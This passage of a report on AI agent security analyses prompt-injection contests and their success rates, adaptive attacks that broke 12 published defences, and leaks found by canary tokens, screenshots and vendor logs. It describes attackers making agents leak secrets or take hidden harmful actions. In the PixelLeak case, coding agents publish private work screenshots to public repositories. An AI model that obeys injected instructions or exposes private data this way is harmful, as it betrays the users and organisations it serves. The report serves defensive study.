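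Zou and colleagues define the contest's success rate as a share of user sessions, and a session could contain several attempts. Attackers breached confidentiality in 7.8% of sessions when they talked to the agent directly and 29.8% when they hid instructions in content the agent read, for a combined rate of 17.1%. Across all kinds of violation, 12.7% of sessions succeeded. Dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives a rate of about 3.4% per attempt.

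In the later Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, also run by Gray Swan, participants could instead try an attack, read the agent's response, and then decide whether to submit it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 of these chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, which gives a success rate of 3.2% per chat or 12.8% per submission. The published rates for individual models are percentages of chats, and range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They may be slightly too low, because participants could have overlooked a success and not submitted it.

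| Contest | People | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject, first phase | 621 | 370,724 submissions | About 3,000 | 0.8% of submissions |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | 12.7% of sessions, or 3.4% of attempts |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | 464 | 271,588 chats, of which participants submitted 67,634 | 8,648 | 3.2% of chats, or 12.8% of submissions |
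| hackmyclaw | About 2,000 | About 6,000 | 0 | 0% |

The definition of success matters as much as the number of attempts. In most Arena scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and also conceal it in its answer to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of chats, nearly twice its published success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in between 1% and 3% of chats. Concealment makes an attack worse, because a user who notices can change a password or warn a colleague. But for leaks of private data, the rates that ignore concealment are closer to what a user would want to know, because the data has leaked whether or not the agent mentions it.

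The success rates from the two Gray Swan contests can't be compared to show how much safer models became. Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions in the first contest and 3.2% of chats in the second, which also had different models and a stricter definition of success.

Running the same attacks on an old model and a new one gives a fairer comparison. Dziemian and colleagues did this with 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the Arena against at least one model. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. The improvement is probably real, but the test may exaggerate it because the collection included hundreds of attacks that people had developed against the older Gemini, and nobody had yet had a chance to adapt one to the newer model.

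### What a rate of 0.5% means for a persistent attacker

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in the Arena, 0.5%. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. An attacker with a free afternoon could make 100 attempts, so even the best result in the contest would offer limited protection against someone determined.

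The calculation assumes that all scenarios were equally difficult, but participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37. If they spread their attempts evenly, the success rate was about 1.4% in those 13 scenarios and zero in the other 24. A hundred attempts would then succeed at least once about 76% of the time in a vulnerable scenario, or 27% of the time averaged across all 37. The overall rate of 0.5% therefore makes some uses of the model look more dangerous than they were in the contest and others much safer.

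A real attacker also doesn't have to practise on the victim. She can open her own account with the same assistant, try emails until one works, and send only that one. The victim's risk then depends on how often a successful attack works again. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed, but for Claude and GPT models at least half worked. An attacker who sent such an email to people with similar assistants could expect to succeed with about half of them, not 0.5%. Radware refined its ShadowLeak email in a similar way, through repeated failures.

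In practice this attacker would face some obstacles that the contest removed. The victims' mailboxes would differ from her own, and the vendor might notice her experiments or change the model before she finished.

### Why a filter seemed to help the attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, but they used fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones. The researchers let attackers adapt to each defence, using automated methods and an online contest with more than 500 participants, and broke all 12. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. In one set of tests, a standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, whereas an automated search that could revise its attacks succeeded in 75% of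 cases.

People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one, and the search succeeded in 69%. This is weak evidence about which is the better attacker, because it compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Automated attackers have improved since then. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Red succeeded in far more of the Arena's scenarios than people had.

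For each defence, the organisers set the same task twice, once with the defence and once without. Oddly, attacks sometimes succeeded more often with the defence. One defence was a filter from the company Protect AI that blocks text it suspects of containing an attack. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.8% of submissions succeeded without the filter and 32.5% succeeded with it. A similar filter called PromptGuard appeared to make five of the six models tested easier to attack.

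A filter that only blocks suspicious text is unlikely to help an attacker, so a more likely explanation is that the two groups of submissions differed. More experienced participants may have spent longer on the defended tasks, or people may have reused attacks they had already perfected. The prizes could also have affected the rate. Shorter successful attacks scored more points, and the shortest for each task won $200, so someone with a working attack had good reason to keep submitting shorter versions. Each version that worked would have counted as another success.

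Nasr and colleagues also warn that beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly can make a system look safer by adding thousands of failures. A contest that attracts more of the public will tend to report a lower success rate for the same agent.

### A few people find most of the attacks

In the Arena, the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the chats, submissions and successes. One person contributed a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. For two of the models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, successes rose sharply around the time participants discovered reusable attacks like these. Those two models would have looked considerably safer if a handful of people had not taken part.

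The attacks also varied in quality. The organisers kept 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, and these worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks they kept from Qwen3, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Counting each success equally understates the importance of the few people who can beat a strong model, because their attacks are likely to work on almost any other model.

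Because the rates depend on a few people, they are a poor guide to absolute risk, but the ranking of the models is more trustworthy. The organisers hid the models' names, so participants couldn't choose targets by reputation. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and the order stayed much the same throughout the contest. A company choosing between two models could reasonably use the ranking, as long as it didn't treat 0.5% as the chance of losing its own data.

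For the same reason, a contest with a small prize may reveal little about skilled attackers, who can earn more elsewhere. Google's reward for one serious report can exceed a third of the Arena's prize pool.

### hackmyclaw: 6,000 emails and no leak

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval, an OpenClaw user, set up a contest out of curiosity. Its website, HackMyClaw (2026), invited anyone to email an OpenClaw assistant called Fiu and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Its only special protection was about 15 lines of instructions telling it never to disclose the file or obey certain kinds of request in an email. It could send email, and the only safeguard against it replying without its owner's approval was another instruction. The prize for the first person to obtain the secrets rose to $1,000.

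*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that after three days the AI agent, Fiu, had received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders. Google suspended Fiu's email account because the traffic looked like fraud. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) gives the final totals as 2,000 people and 6,000 attempts, none of which obtained the secrets.

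Zero successes can put an upper limit on the chance of success, though they do not prove that it is zero. If each email had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance that all 6,000 would fail would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰⁰. This is about 5% when *p* is 0.05%, and lower when *p* is higher. By the usual 95% standard, the result therefore rules out a success rate above about 0.05% per email. This limit is approximately three divided by the number of failures, or 3/6,000.

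That would be an impressive result, a tenth of the lowest rate in the Arena. But the emails were not independent, as Irarrázaval's own account makes clear:

- After a few hundred attacks, Fiu began to skip emails that looked like more of the same. Irarrázaval had to restart it several times.
- Around the 500th email, Fiu noted in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise". Later emails therefore reached an agent that already expected an attack.
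- Fiu read its mail in batches, at first every hour and later every three hours, so it saw many attacks together.
- Fiu rarely replied, because answering everyone would have cost too much. Most people sent a single attack and learned nothing from its failure.

A reader raised the problem with batches in the discussion under *HackMyClaw*, posted by hentrep (2026) on Hacker News. A cleverly disguised request for the secrets is much easier to recognise among 20 clumsy requests for the same file. Irarrázaval agreed that this affected the test and called the exercise "not fully realistic". He defended the lack of replies on the grounds that most people would not let an OpenClaw assistant answer strangers without approval. That is fair for ordinary use, but an attacker practising on her own copy would see every response.

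Rough calculations show how much these problems weaken the limit. If Fiu effectively ignored half of the emails, only 3,000 attempts would count and the limit would double to 0.1%. If each sender's attempts were so alike that they amounted to one, 2,000 would count and the limit would be 0.15%. If only 50 of the senders were highly skilled, the contest would show only that no more than about 6% of such people could be expected to succeed under the same conditions. All three results are compatible with a safe assistant, but the last is also compatible with an assistant that one expert in 20 could steal data from.

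The limit also applies only to the kind of email people sent. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 messages with the agent would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once. In *BrokenClaw Part 7*, the pseudonymous veganmosfet (2026) reports getting an OpenClaw assistant on a newer Claude model, Opus 4.8, to run an attacker's code when its user asked for a summary of an email. So one skilled person can succeed against a similar assistant after thousands of others have failed.

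Irarrázaval also concluded that simple instructions work. The contest cannot establish this, because he didn't run a second assistant without the 15 lines. Claude Opus 4.6 might have protected the file anyway, and he suggests that the choice of model was probably why nobody succeeded. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion had given similar instructions to an OpenClaw agent running on Kimi K2.5, and it disclosed secrets to his friends without any attack.

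The result is still informative, because thousands of people, including some who knew the subject well, failed to get one file out of a lightly protected assistant. Willison, who had long been sceptical of defences that rely on the model, took it as a sign that training against these attacks was having an effect. He still advised against using an agent wherever a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

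### What contests leave out

Contest organisers choose where the attacker's text enters and what counts as a leak. In several of the cases above, researchers had to find these themselves, as Aim did with Teams in EchoLeak and Tenable did with Bing's links. A simulated inbox with a few imitation tools has no Teams or Bing, so nobody can find such a flaw in it. hackmyclaw allowed attacks only by email and banned attacks on the server. This was sensible for a hobby project, but it excluded the open control panels and malicious skills that had put many OpenClaw owners at risk.

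In other respects, contests make the attacker's job easier. Participants in the Arena could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally protect their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper limit on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That limit doesn't cover an attacker who can send a second message after seeing the first response. In *Agents of Chaos*, for example, Jarvis disclosed the Social Security number only on the second request.

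A success rate also doesn't measure how useful the agent remains. An assistant that ignored all its mail would get a perfect score in any of these contests. Fiu developed a milder form of this problem. When someone congratulated it on the contest's popularity, it thanked them but warned that the compliment might be an attempt to win its trust before asking for secrets. An owner would soon tire of an assistant that treated clients like this. Nasr and colleagues measured a similar loss of usefulness from filters. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a filter and only 39% with the one from Protect AI. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest, the organisers set each detector to flag fewer than 5% of harmless test emails. Even at that rate, an assistant might withhold four or five emails a day from someone who receives 100, which could be too many.

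The rates also don't reflect how much data an attack exposes. A successful attack in LLMail-Inject exposed at most one profit forecast, while one on Copilot could expose much of an employee's mailbox. A company might reasonably prefer an agent that can be fooled 2% of the time but can read only one calendar over an agent that can be fooled 0.5% of the time but can read everything.

Contest results also go out of date, partly because vendors use them. Gray Swan gives AI companies the successful attacks on their own models, and the companies can train new models to resist them. This is one of the main benefits of a contest for users, but it means that a good score on last year's attacks may show only that a model was trained to resist those particular attacks. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the Arena every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. New contests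 are expensive, however, and a vendor that wants a good score for a product launch has an incentive to reuse the old attacks.

Vendors could close several of these gaps by holding contests on their finished products, using test accounts filled with invented mail. Entrants would face the real filters and could look for faults in the links, memory and connected services as well as in the model. The vendor could publish how many experienced entrants succeeded, how long the first success took and how often the winning attack worked when staff repeated it. It could also mix ordinary requests into the same accounts to check that the agent still answered them.

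## Leaks found by other means than attack

Contest organisers decide in advance where an attack can begin. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, private data leaked at points that no contest covered, and none of the leaks was found by attacking an agent. The security company Dragos planted bait and waited for thieves to take it. Another firm, Glow, found internal screenshots that agents had left in public. The companies that ran the products and their customers discovered the other two cases, a fault in Microsoft's Copilot and a theft through an AI chat product called Drift.

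### Bait in two million prompts

The company that makes an agent often doesn't run the model behind it. It sends each request to an inference provider, which runs models on its own computers. Sometimes the request goes through a service such as OpenRouter, which distributes requests among many providers. Each company on the route can see the full text, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a digest by the website anoni.net. If the manager's assistant worked this way, all of these companies could see her doctor's letter.

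An outsider can't legally break into a provider to see whether anyone is copying prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a study that used canary tokens instead. A canary token is a decoy credential or link that alerts its owner when anyone uses it. From July to November 2026, HD Moore's team at Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts, each containing tokens that appeared nowhere else. Some tokens were working keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, but they opened empty accounts that recorded everything a visitor did.

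KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains how the team connected each alert to its source. Every token was unique, so Dragos could look up the prompt that had carried it and that prompt's model, route and privacy setting. The team also mapped the routes. Each request included the address of an image on Dragos's server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. Faulty requests produced error messages in which each company had wrapped the next company's message inside its own. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

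Carroll and Curry had opened strangers' records to prove the leak at McHire, but Dragos only had to watch its own bait.

### Who took the bait

The worst leaks were at three hosting providers, where attackers were stealing customers' requests. The earliest theft dated from mid-July. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that none of the three knew about the attackers until Dragos told them.

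In the largest theft, attackers took a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. That is roughly one key for every 10,000 prompts in the study, but the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to that provider in those periods. They tried some of the keys within hours, looked for more credentials and attempted to create user accounts so they could return. One attacker apparently had access to two of the providers, because a single rented server used keys from both.

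Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model processed them. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems. KBY Technologies points out that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause. If it is right, customers could not have prevented the theft with Zero Data Retention, because the attacker would have copied the requests before the setting mattered. Under that setting, the provider is not supposed to store prompts or answers after processing them. In the other two thefts, some of the stolen requests had the setting turned on.

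Other leaks needed no break-in. On an open marketplace for access to models, sellers offered the lowest price, then logged and read their customers' prompts. Dragos saw people on what looked like home internet connections opening links from the prompts and guessing passwords by hand. One person in France entered passwords from two prompts into a remote login for a server that Dragos controlled. Some customers' prompts could reach the marketplace without their knowledge, because one routing service was forwarding some of its traffic there without disclosing it. The service's operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

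The links also exposed a Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name. KBY Technologies reports that from July to October the lab opened the planted links in over half of the prompts it received from Dragos. It opened them in about two-thirds of the requests that Dragos had marked as Zero Data Retention or no data collection. Prompts sent to some American hosting companies that resell the lab's models triggered the same behavior.

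### What a used token proves

The stolen AWS keys are strong evidence that somebody had obtained the text of the prompts containing them and was trying to profit from it. Each key existed in only one prompt, and no legitimate process needs to log in with a key it finds there and then search for more credentials.

A fetched link is weaker evidence, because software opens links for many reasons. On 24 November the Chinese AI company MiniMax responded to OpenRouter's account of the findings. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件*, MiniMax said that its security monitoring had copied links from some forwarded requests, including requests marked Zero Data Retention, into a log and automatically opened some of the links. MiniMax switched the system off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the logged links. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that outsiders had received anything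 else.

That explanation is plausible, but the practice can still cause harm. By logging links, the provider keeps part of the prompt, which the customer had asked it not to do. The link itself may also be the secret, as with a shared document that anyone with the address can open.

A scanner would also not explain everything Dragos recorded at the unnamed lab. Twenty-four days after one prompt was sent, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy of the rest. This is better evidence of retention than thousands of automated visits, because it shows that people could still look up the text more than three weeks later.

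A stolen key shows that a prompt leaked somewhere on its route, but it may not show which company lost it, particularly if the route includes a system that Dragos could not identify. It also doesn't prove that the thief took anyone else's prompts. Dragos considers it almost certain that the thief did, since the providers handled real requests alongside the bait and it is hard to see how a thief would have picked out only Dragos's. Only the providers can say how many real customers were affected.

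The bait also can't show when a theft began if it began before the study. One provider, Together, called its notice "prompt leakage for requests in June and July of 2026". Dragos started sending prompts in July, so it could not have detected a leak in June.

If nobody uses a token, that is much weaker evidence in the other direction. Suppose a thief copies 20 of the prompts and tries one key in 50. The chance that at least one token raises an alarm is

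1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

so the theft would go unnoticed two times out of three. With 200 stolen keys, the chance of an alarm rises to about 98%. This is why Dragos needed so many prompts, and why a company that plants a single fake key should not be reassured by its silence. A thief who wants the contents of people's email, and has no interest in cloud accounts, might never touch a key at all.

### Who learned which providers had leaked

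Dragos notified the three hosting providers but did not name them publicly. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published three days after Moore's post, the company removed three providers from its service. It also withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints, the connections through which providers offer particular models, in some cases as a precaution. OpenRouter did not name the providers it removed, and neither company has said whether they are the three that Dragos notified.

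OpenRouter wrote to every customer it thought might be affected and found no breach of its own systems. But a business that bought directly from one of the breached providers depended on that provider for a warning. By 22 November OpenRouter could link to notices from Together, Novita and Phala, and it acknowledged that some affected providers had not published one. Withholding the names may have made the providers more willing to cooperate with Dragos, but it also left their customers unable to tell whether to replace passwords that had appeared in prompts.

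Repairs of this kind are unusually easy to check from outside because anyone can send a provider new bait every day. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to do this, and it restores an endpoint's lost label only after the endpoint passes validation. By contrast, when OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak, Radware could only repeat its attack and couldn't be sure what a failure meant. Moore's title recommends canary tokens to everyone. That advice serves Dragos's interests as a security company, but customers can plant the tokens without buying anything from it.

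### PixelLeak: screenshots in public view

The prompts in the Dragos study leaked after the customer had sent them to a model. In September 2026, Glow reported that coding agents had been publishing private material with no attacker involved. Glow's *PixelLeak* describes more than 13,000 internal images on GitHub from over 300 organisations. Corvin (2026) gives the exact number of organisations in the headline *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*.

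The leak began with a routine request, when developers asked their agents to show colleagues how a screen looked before and after a design change. People can attach images to a GitHub review through the website, but agents usually work through the command line, which had no way to do this. The agents therefore put the images in a public repository, where anyone could see them, and linked to them from the private review.

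Glow reproduced this with Claude Code and a version of the game Minesweeper. In its reasoning, the agent noted that the project was private and that GitHub would not show reviewers images stored there. It then created a public repository for the images. The agent had diagnosed the technical problem correctly and its solution worked, but it did not treat the project's privacy as a reason to keep the screenshots private too.

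At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the images showed a utility company's billing records. At a financial firm, they included the screen staff use to withdraw dollars for a named client. The most extensive leak was at a software vendor, where agents began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill and applied it to every piece of work. They uploaded more than a thousand images and recordings, with summaries of features weeks or months from release.

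About a third of the affected organisations had developers using gitshot, a small free tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews and files them under its own tag, which made these images easy to recognise. Glow found more than 100 public accounts leaking internal work through gitshot. The other images had no common label. In 93% of all cases, the images were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username, so a search of the employer's official GitHub pages would have missed them.

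Glow advises companies to start by searching the personal accounts of people who contribute to their private projects, including those who have left. Outsiders can't normally see who these contributors are, so a company can search for its own screenshots more thoroughly than Glow could. The true number of affected organisations is therefore probably higher than 343.

The leak was hard for employers to notice because the agent ran on an employee's laptop and uploaded the images to an account the company did not control. Also, programs that search public code for secrets usually read text, and these secrets were in pictures. Glow sells security for the laptops and other devices on which agents run, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation. But the images themselves are good evidence, and at least the manufacturer's were still public when Glow wrote to it.

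Glow began contacting the organisations on 9 September, 20 days before it published, and did not name them. Disclosure was difficult because there was no single vendor to write to. Each employer had to persuade current or former staff to delete files from their personal accounts. Deleting the files does not remove copies that strangers have already downloaded, so Glow also advises companies to replace any password or key legible in a picture.

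PixelLeak involved no hostile instructions, so a test built around them would not have revealed it. The Minesweeper experiment reproduced it with an ordinary task. Researchers could find more failures like this by giving agents routine work in a realistic private project and checking what had become public. Agent makers could also write ordinary code that prompts the developer for confirmation before an agent creates anything public.

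### Copilot and the confidential label

Glow could find the screenshots because they were on the open internet. Nobody outside a company could have seen Microsoft 365 Copilot mishandle that company's confidential emails. Organisations can label emails as confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot from processing them, but in early 2026 Copilot was summarising some of those emails. The fault affected messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and Microsoft attributed it to a coding error.

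The fault was detected on 21 January, according to Microsoft's notice to customers (CW1226324). Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February, so the fault lasted at least about two weeks after its discovery. The general public first heard of it four weeks after the detection, when the news site BleepingComputer reported on the notice on 18 February. It is unclear whether a customer or a Microsoft employee noticed the fault first, or how long it had existed by then. No outside security researcher appears to have helped find it.

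Microsoft said that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see. An employee who asked Copilot about her own sent mail could have opened the same message herself, so the fault was much less dangerous than EchoLeak, which sent data to a stranger. But an organisation that sets such a policy wants to keep certain text away from the AI system altogether, perhaps because of a promise to a client. It also may not want confidential details in a summary, which an employee can paste into another document without the label.

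An outside researcher could have tested for this failure by buying a business account, setting the policy, putting a labelled email in every folder and asking Copilot about each one. The test is dull and would need repeating after every update, so researchers looking for a striking demonstration or a bounty have little reason to do it. Customers have more reason, but most probably assume a control works once they have switched it on.

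An outsider who ran the test would learn about only one account, and would need Microsoft's logs to find out which organisations had been affected and which emails Copilot had summarised.

### Salesloft Drift: stolen tokens

Drift was an AI chat product from Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Companies used it on their websites to talk to potential customers, and many connected it to their Salesforce databases to save the customers' details. Drift connected to these databases using access tokens, which are stored credentials that let one program access another without asking for a password each time. Unlike the canary tokens that Dragos planted, these were working credentials.

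In August 2025, criminals used Drift's tokens to copy data from the Salesforce databases of Salesloft's customers. Google's threat analysts, who call the group UNC6395, dated the theft from 8 August to at least 18 August and estimated that it could have affected more than 700 organisations. The thieves searched the copied data for passwords and for keys to other services. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen material. The thieves also used tokens for Drift's email connection to access a few Google Workspace mailboxes.

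Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the thefts began. Google published its warning on 26 August. The companies' statements don't make clear who first noticed the unusual activity, but it was someone who could see how the tokens were being used. There is no public sign that an outside researcher had warned Salesloft.

The intrusion had started much earlier. Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated for Salesloft, found that the intruder had accessed Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. The intruder later reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens from them. Evidence of the intrusion existed for months in records that only Salesloft and its suppliers could read.

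An outside researcher would have learned nothing about the danger by trying prompt injection on a Drift chatbot, as Carroll and Curry did with Olivia at McHire, because the thieves didn't need to mislead the model. To find out how well Salesloft protected its tokens, a researcher would have had to break into Salesloft, which no responsible researcher would do without permission. The victims included Palo Alto Networks and Tenable. Tenable's researchers were studying ChatGPT that year, but their skill didn't protect the company from a weakness in its sales software.

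Customers could have set their own trap. The thieves were searching Salesforce records for AWS keys, so a company that had put a canary key in an old support ticket might have received an alert as soon as the thieves tried it. The alert would not have prevented the theft, but it could have shortened the twelve days.

### What outsiders could see

The table sets out which evidence was available in each case.

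| Case | Who found it | Evidence available outside | Evidence only companies had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen prompts | Dragos | Use of its own keys and links | Which real customers lost data, and when the theft began |
| PixelLeak | Glow | Images on public pages | Who works on each private project |
| Copilot and confidential emails | Unclear | Copilot's answers in a test account | Which customers' emails Copilot summarised |
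| Salesloft Drift | Companies handling the tokens or the data | Almost nothing before the theft | Stored tokens, access logs and the earlier intrusion |

Outsiders did well at finding leaks that left traces where they could watch, either on a public website or in an account they had set up as a trap. An outsider could have produced the traces left by the Copilot fault, but apparently nobody did. In the Drift case, the useful evidence was in internal logs from the beginning.

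Most of the researchers described so far studied famous assistants that anyone can sign up for. They have less incentive to test a chat window on a sales page, where finding a flaw won't bring the attention or possible bounty that one in ChatGPT would. Yet Drift, which supplied such chat windows, held credentials that gave access to hundreds of organisations' customer records. Carroll and Curry examined McHire only because Reddit users had complained that its chatbot, Olivia, talked nonsense. Without those complaints, they might not have discovered that the password "123456" worked.

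### Why the known cases cannot give a success rate

A list of disclosures doesn't show what share of all privacy failures outsiders catch, because it leaves out the failures they missed. With 40 published flaws, outsiders could have caught 80% of the total if they missed 10, or 10% if they missed 360.

The list can also mislead people about which failures are common. Suppose agents have 100 flaws like EchoLeak and 100 weaknesses in how companies store tokens. Outsiders find 80 of the EchoLeak-type flaws but only 5 of the storage weaknesses, because they can't look inside the companies. Then 94% of the known flaws involve hidden instructions, although the two problems are equally common. Someone who planned a security budget from that list would spend far too little on protecting stored tokens.

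Statisticians sometimes estimate an unknown total by comparing two separate searches. If two teams examine the same product and find mostly the same flaws, few probably remain. But this works only for flaws that at least one team had some chance of finding. Two teams of prompt injection experts could find exactly the same flaws in a chatbot and both miss an intruder in its maker's cloud account.

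Researchers may also be unable to publish the flaws they find. Anthropic's jailbreak programme, for example, requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Vendors also fix flaws that their own staff discover, usually without telling anyone. Those flaws belong in the total, but counting them as failures would be unfair to a company that fixed them before anyone lost data. A more useful total would include only the flaws that exposed someone's information, but the company may not know that figure, just as the three hosting providers did not know until Dragos wrote to them.

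Choosing products at random would remove one source of bias. A research group could list the AI products that have access to email or customer records, draw 50, and spend a week testing each with the owners' permission. If it found a serious leak in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such products with a serious leak that can be found in a week would be about 10% to 34%. That range is wide, and the study would miss leaks that take longer than a week to find. But it would cover products like Drift as well as ChatGPT, and it would record the 40 searches that found no serious leak, a result researchers now rarely publish.

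## Legal protection and access for outside researchers

A research group that wanted to test 50 randomly chosen AI products would need permission from 50 companies, many of which would probably never answer. Researchers who go ahead without permission risk prosecution, a lawsuit or the loss of their accounts. Vendors can remove much of that risk by promising not to act against researchers. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving a few chosen organisations far more access than ordinary outsiders have, in exchange for limits on what those organisations can publish.

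### Computer-misuse law

In the United States, the main criminal risk comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access one has. A researcher who attacks her own assistant in a test mailbox she set up faces fairly little risk. Carroll and Curry took a bigger risk when they logged in to McHire with a guessed password and opened strangers' records.

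The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which involved a police officer who took money to look up a license plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he broke his department's rules. On that reading, breaking a website's terms of service alone is probably not a federal crime. The Court left open whether a written rule can put part of a computer off limits, or only a technical barrier.

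Prompt injection is hard to classify under this law. The attacker sends an email, which anyone may do, and the victim's agent, which has permission to read the mailbox, follows the instructions in it. A prosecutor could argue that the attacker used the agent to enter a mailbox she had no permission to access, and her lawyer could answer that she never entered anything. A researcher who owns both the sending and receiving accounts mostly avoids this question, which is another reason to use planted data.

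In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers someone who accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, takes care to avoid harm, and uses the findings mainly to make that kind of product safer. It does not cover someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner.

The policy makes federal prosecution less likely, but it does not bind state prosecutors, and a later administration can withdraw it. It also doesn't stop companies from suing under the Act if they have lost at least $5,000. The cost of investigating an intrusion can count towards that sum, and a few days of a security team's time would reach it. The policy is written for research into security flaws, so a researcher who studies how often an assistant reveals one client's details to another without being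 asked, and with no attacker involved, can't be sure that her work qualifies.

### Copyright law and the refused exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office, and security researchers have one. But that exemption covers a program on someone else's computer only if the computer's owner or operator gives permission, so it is little help to people testing ChatGPT or Copilot.

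In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for a new exemption from Section 1201 to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the request, but the Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress agreed with the Office. The Office accepted that the research mattered but concluded that Section 1201 was not the obstacle. Companies controlled the researchers' accounts and could close them, and a copyright exemption would not restore a closed account. Much of what the researchers described, such as writing unusual prompts, might not count as bypassing a digital lock.

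That reasoning is mildly reassuring for people who test agents with ordinary text, but it doesn't bind a court. Damages under the statute start at $200 for each act of circumvention. In Microsoft's email contest, the successful teams needed an average of 506 submissions to get past the language model judge. If a company sued over similar work on a live product, and a court treated each submission as a separate act, the minimum would be about $101,000. A court would probably not go that far, but a graduate student deciding whether to start such a project has to consider the possibility.

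The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027. A better-argued request could succeed on the legal point then, but it would not solve the account problem.

### Terms of service and account bans

Many AI companies' terms forbid users to probe or get around safeguards, which is what most red teaming involves. The usual penalty is a ban, which a company can impose without going to court, even in the middle of an experiment. When the film artist Reid Southen tested whether Midjourney's image generator would reproduce scenes from films, Midjourney banned him, then banned him again after he opened a new account. A company may also suspend an account without objecting to the research, as Google did during the hackmyclaw contest.

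A ban hurts more when the researcher relies on the company's other services. Someone who tests Gemini from her everyday Google account could lose her own email and documents. Researchers can open separate accounts for testing, but some terms of service forbid that too. Those who need a vendor's goodwill for future access have another reason to study something else.

### Safe harbours and their limits

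In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, lead author on the FLARE-AI survey of reporting systems, and other researchers asked companies to make a legal commitment not to sue over good-faith research that follows responsible disclosure rules, and a technical commitment not to suspend researchers' accounts for it. Because a company that selects its own researchers can leave out its critics, the paper suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers, or that those who are banned should at least have a fair appeal.

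Vendors have good reason not to exempt anyone from automatic blocking. Criminals will claim to be researchers, an email that steals a stranger's mail looks the same in the vendor's logs whoever wrote it, and the vendor may have to act within minutes. Vendors have less reason to refuse to restore the account later, once the researcher has sent in a report, shown that the mailbox was her own and deleted what she collected, because a thief is unlikely to do any of those things.

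In January 2026 HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty programme, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorised, to take no legal action over it, and to waive terms of service that conflict with it. Researchers benefit when more companies adopt the same text because they don't have to interpret a different promise for each vendor. HackerOne also benefits, since it earns its money from companies that run bounty programmes.

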